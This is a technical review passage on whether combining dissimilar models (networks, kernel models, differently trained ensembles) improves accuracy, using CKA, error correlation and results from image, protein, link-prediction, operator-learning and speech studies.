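Comparing results across tasks mixes the effects of similarity and task difficulty. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues avoided this by keeping the task and one model fixed. They paired a residual network, which classified 76.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, with partners that differed from it in starting weights, training settings, architecture, training objective or training data. In the main comparison, all partners were between 74% and 78% accurate. Those that differed only in starting weights were the same-family control.

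Error inconsistency rose in roughly the order of this list, and the ensemble's improvement rose linearly with it. As inconsistency rose, the ensemble also got a larger share of the disputed images right, because differently trained models tended to be more confident on the images that only they got right. ALIGN, the most different partner, was trained on images paired with text. It was 75.5% accurate alone and 83.4% accurate when combined with the residual network. Unless averaging corrected images that both models got wrong, the gain of 6.9 points over the residual network alone requires an error inconsistency of at least 14.8%.

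Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested how different two models' features were, though not with CKA. They pooled the features, kept the most diverse ones and trained a linear classifier on them. To reach 76% accuracy, the classifier needed 2,304 features when the models differed only in starting weights, 1,392 when they differed in architecture and 512 when they differed in training data. On average, then, pairs with more distinct features also gave larger gains.

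The largest gains may come more from the additional training data than from the way the models represent images. Adding ALIGN raised the accuracy of a network trained only on ImageNet from 80.9% to 84.9%, but it raised the accuracy of BiT, which had already been trained on a much larger collection, only from 82.9% to 83.2%. A network and a kernel model trained on the same digits are more like the pairs with different architectures, whose errors differed less.

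Lower CKA predicted larger gains in an experiment on molecular structures. Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Co-Folding with a Soup of Representations*, combined AlphaFold3 with three other models that predict how proteins and other molecules fit together. They chose one model as the anchor, translated the others' internal representations into its space with small learned maps, and averaged them. The anchor then generated a structure from the average. Gains were larger when a partner's representation had a lower CKA with the anchor's and a larger magnitude.

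Low CKA was also more common when the models predicted different structures, so it may have been an indirect measure of disagreement. Differences between representations also matter more when one averages the representations themselves.

Jang and colleagues then used CKA to choose partners for one anchor, ESMFold2:

| Partners | Acceptable antibody–antigen structures (%) | High-quality protein–protein structures (%) |
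|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 44.5 |
| All three | 62.9 | 48.5 |
| Only the one with the lowest CKA | 65.3 | 45.3 |

Choosing the least similar partner produced four more acceptable structures out of 170 than using all three, but nine fewer high-quality structures out of 274. Selecting a partner by low CKA therefore had no consistent advantage.

Usama and Chang argue that low CKA has little to do with whether models make different errors. They gave language models 800 reasoning problems and compared all 91 pairs among 14 of the models. CKA was higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same answer (0.906). They did not combine any models, so the study provides no direct evidence about gains.

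The result also depends on where they measured. They used middle layers at the end of the question, before the models had written an answer. When they split each model's layers at the point where a linear classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the answer would be right, average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Ordinary CKA also rises as the number of inputs falls, so subsets of different sizes could account for part of the difference between 0.951 and 0.906.

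*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports a positive link between diversity and accuracy gain for networks whose weights are averaged instead of their outputs. With nine networks, the gain rose by 0.179 per unit of feature diversity, measured as 1 minus CKA, and by 0.297 per unit of prediction diversity. The units differ, so these slopes do not show which measure predicts the gain better. Weight averaging requires networks of the same design, so it cannot combine a network with a kernel model.

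The condition for a useful partner explains much of the conflict between these studies. A weaker model helps only if the correlation between the two models' errors is below the ratio of their error sizes. Representational similarity can at most indicate the correlation, so it is more likely to predict gains when the candidate partners are about equally accurate, as in the main ImageNet comparison, than across tasks where the accuracy gap and the number of errors both vary.

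### More runs or more kinds of model?

A mixed group of models can look complementary just because it has many members. *Oracle, will I ever learn?* (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin, 2026) controlled for this in link prediction, the task of filling in missing facts such as the capital of France. For each question, a model ranks all possible answers and gets 1 divided by the rank of the correct one. Its score is the average over all questions, so a model that always ranked the correct answer second would score 0.5.

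Méroué and colleagues trained 12 types of model 20 times each with different random seeds. For each group of models, the oracle takes the best rank that any member gives the correct answer. The table's columns are three standard data sets.

| Oracle score | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | CoDEx-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 runs of the best single type | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 24 runs, two of each type | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
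| 20 runs, mix chosen for a high oracle score | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Repeated runs of one model type were enough to get most of the oracle gain. On CoDEx-S, for example, single runs of the best type averaged 0.45, and 20 of them together had an oracle score of 0.64. Mixing types added at most 0.03, even though the mix was chosen to maximise the oracle score. Without the first row of the table, one could easily credit the whole improvement to model variety.

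Repeated runs help some model types more than others. One rule-based method is deterministic, so 20 runs of it scored exactly the same as one. A kernel model with many random features changes little from one draw to the next. But two runs of the strongest network type differed in which queries they solved about as much as runs of two different embedding models did. A network therefore gains much more from a second run than a kernel model does, so a pair of networks is the harder baseline to beat.

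These results concern oracle scores, which also rise with random variation. Méroué and colleagues did not combine the predictions or measure how similar the representations were.

### Making networks dissimilar on purpose

Experiments that change the representations can test whether dissimilarity itself causes a gain. *Exploring new ways* (2023) trained networks one after another and penalised each new network if linear regression could predict its intermediate features from those of the earlier ones. Error consistency fell by 3 to 7 percentage points, while the accuracy of single networks changed little. Ensembles of every size up to five were more accurate than same-sized ensembles of independently trained networks.

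This is the best evidence that dissimilar representations can cause a gain, because the comparison keeps the number of models fixed. But the effect on errors was small, even though the penalty made the representations very dissimilar.

Abe and colleagues found that rewarding disagreement between outputs made most ensembles of large networks worse. A penalty on hidden features may be less harmful because the networks can still give the same confident answer to an easy image. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear CKA for such a penalty. The method picks an earlier network at random, computes the CKA between its middle layers and those of the network being trained on the same batch, and adds a multiple of the average CKA to the loss.

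### A kernel partner or a second network?

Lu and colleagues did not compare a kernel partner with a second network. *Neural means and kernel corrections for operator learning* (Shmalo, 2026) comes close to this comparison. One task is to predict the stress in an elastic plate at 41 × 41 points from the load along its top edge. The kernel model was exact kernel ridge regression with a Matérn kernel, which depends on distance, as the Gaussian does, but produces less smooth functions. With a budget of 20,000 simulated examples, the kernel model had an error of 5.19%, and five networks had errors between 4.70% and 4.99%.

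The errors of any two networks had a correlation between 0.86 and 0.96, compared with 0.79 to 0.89 for the kernel model and a network. The kernel model erred somewhat differently, but it was also less accurate, and the two effects nearly cancel. For a network with an error of 4.70% and correlations in the middle of each range, the formula for combining two predictors with the best weights gives an error of about 4.59% with an equally accurate second network and 4.67% with the kernel model. With the correlations that most favour the kernel model (0.96 between networks and 0.79 between the kernel model and a network), the errors are 4.65% and 4.62%, so adding the kernel model helps slightly more.

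Adding more networks has a limit as well. If N models each have an error of e and every pair has a correlation of r, their average has an error of

e√(r + (1 − r)/N),

which can't fall below e√r. With e = 4.7% and r = 0.9, the limit is about 4.5%. Shmalo suspects that the shared errors come from the simulated data, since they are concentrated at the corners of the plate where the simulation is least reliable. Without better simulations this remains an inference, but it is a useful warning. Models can share errors because the labels are wrong, however different their representations are.

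Another experiment favours the kernel model. Shmalo trained networks that received another model's prediction as an extra input. The error was 4.73% with the kernel model's prediction and 4.84% with a second network's, although the two predictions were almost equally accurate. This suggests that the kernel model contributed something a second network did not, but the advantage is only 0.11 percentage points on one task.

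On another task, combining the network with a very different kernel model did not help. Shmalo used the same kind of kernel to predict the light spectrum that a satellite measures from 20 to 24 numbers describing the atmosphere. In one spectral band, the kernel model's error was 40.5% and the network's was 3.99%. The correlation between their errors was only 0.14, but the ratio of the network's error to the kernel model's was even lower, at 0.10, so the best weight on the kernel model was zero.

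In a second band, Shmalo tried networks built on random Fourier features, whose errors could be almost unrelated to the main network's. At one bandwidth, such a network had an error of 31%, and its errors had a correlation of 0.54 with the main network's, just above the threshold of 0.53. At bandwidths that gave much lower correlations, its error was above 140%. No setting was both accurate enough and different enough to help.

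Whether a network or a kernel model is more accurate can depend on the amount of data. On ClimSim, a large climate data set, Shmalo's kernel model explained about 40% of the variance with 10,000 examples and stayed at that level with more. The network did worse than a constant prediction with 1,000 examples, overtook the kernel model at a few hundred thousand and reached 57% with 3.5 million. A kernel model that should get a large weight in the combination on a small data set may therefore need little or none on a large one.

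Speech researchers had seen gains from combining dissimilar models before the 2014 comparison. In *Revisiting Hybrid and GMM-HMM System Combination Techniques*, Swietojanski, Ghoshal and Renals (2013) combined a deep network with Gaussian mixtures, which describe the sounds of each phonetic state as a sum of bell-shaped distributions. On recordings of TED talks, the word error rate was 18.9% for the network and 20.3% for the mixtures. A weighted sum of their log-likelihoods lowered it to 17.3%, a reduction of 8% relative to the network alone.

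Swietojanski and colleagues then trained the network on inputs that the Gaussian-mixture system had adapted to each speaker. The network's error fell to 16.2%, and combining it with the same Gaussian-mixture system lowered it only to 16.0%. They attribute the smaller gain to the shared adaptation, which made the two systems less complementary. But the gap between the systems' error rates had also grown from 1.4 to 4.1 points, and a less accurate system adds less to a combination even if its errors are just as different.

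### Correcting a network's residuals

A kernel model can also predict the network's errors. After training the network m, one computes its residuals on the training data, rᵢ = yᵢ − m(xᵢ), fits kernel ridge regression to them instead of to the labels, and adds the kernel model's prediction to the network's.

The kernel model no longer has to be accurate by itself; it only has to fit a pattern in the residuals. If there is no pattern, a suitable penalty keeps the correction small.

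For the elastic plate, Shmalo's main comparison shows the error falling from 4.86% for a single network to 4.55% with the correction. The step-by-step breakdown gives the correction much less credit:

| Stage | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| One network | 4.86 |
| Combined with a network that also sees the kernel model's prediction | 4.67 |
| More networks added, with weights that vary across the plate | 4.58 |
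| Kernel correction of the remaining residuals | 4.55 |

Here the correction removes only the last 0.03 points. Either the correction can replace most of what the extra models add, or the main comparison omits some of the steps. Shmalo also reports that the correction improved the combined models by only a few hundredths of a point at any bandwidth, so the smaller figure is the safer estimate of what it adds to a good ensemble.

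### Fitting a kernel on a network's features

A closer form of combination uses the network's last hidden layer φ(x) as the input to the kernel, k(φ(x), φ(x′)). The Recursive Feature Machine learns its features without a network, but here the network supplies them. On the satellite task, this removed the kernel model's disadvantage:

| Model | Error in the first band (%) |
|---|---|
| Kernel on the raw inputs | 40.5 |
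| Kernel on inputs rescaled by their influence | 30.0 |
| Published kernel model with tuned length scales | 16.9 |
| Network | 3.99 |
| Kernel on the network's features | 3.82 |

The first two rows come from a lighter fit on 6,000 examples, but Shmalo found that even a fully tuned kernel on the raw inputs was about ten times worse than the kernel on the learned features. Rescaling the inputs closed little of the gap, so identifying which inputs matter was not enough.

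To see what the features changed, Shmalo compared the two Gram matrices. Their effective dimension was almost identical. The difference was in how well they suited the target, which one can measure by

yᵀK⁻¹y,

the squared norm of the smoothest function in the kernel's space that fits the targets y exactly. It is small when inputs with similar targets are also similar under the kernel. Replacing the raw inputs with the network's features reduced it by a factor of 42.

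The kernel had a slightly lower error than the network that supplied its features (3.82% against 3.99%), but each was run only once. An ensemble of networks with different seeds is a better baseline. The networks' errors had a correlation of 0.78, so by the formula above, even an infinitely large ensemble could not get below about 3.9%. In the other two bands, the ensemble limits were 16.2% and 8.0%, and the kernel on learned features reached 16.1% and 7.96%. Learned features therefore made a poor kernel model competitive, but the kernel added little to what the networks could already do.

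Learned features help some kernel models less than this. In *With the Right Representation, Classical Machine Learning Rivals Deep Models*, Dong, Wang and Tewari (2026) used 865 labelled pairs to predict how similar people find two mixtures of odours. They took fixed features of the molecules from a graph network and compared ways of representing a pair of mixtures for simpler models. A kernel that compared pairs by the overall similarity of their mixtures did poorly, but kernel ridge regression improved sharply when its input included the feature-by-feature differences between the two mixtures.

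The kernel model still trailed XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another. XGBoost performed about as well as the specialised deep model on the same kind of input. In this small data set, the kernel model needed both learned features and an input format in which distance reflected the comparison it had to make.
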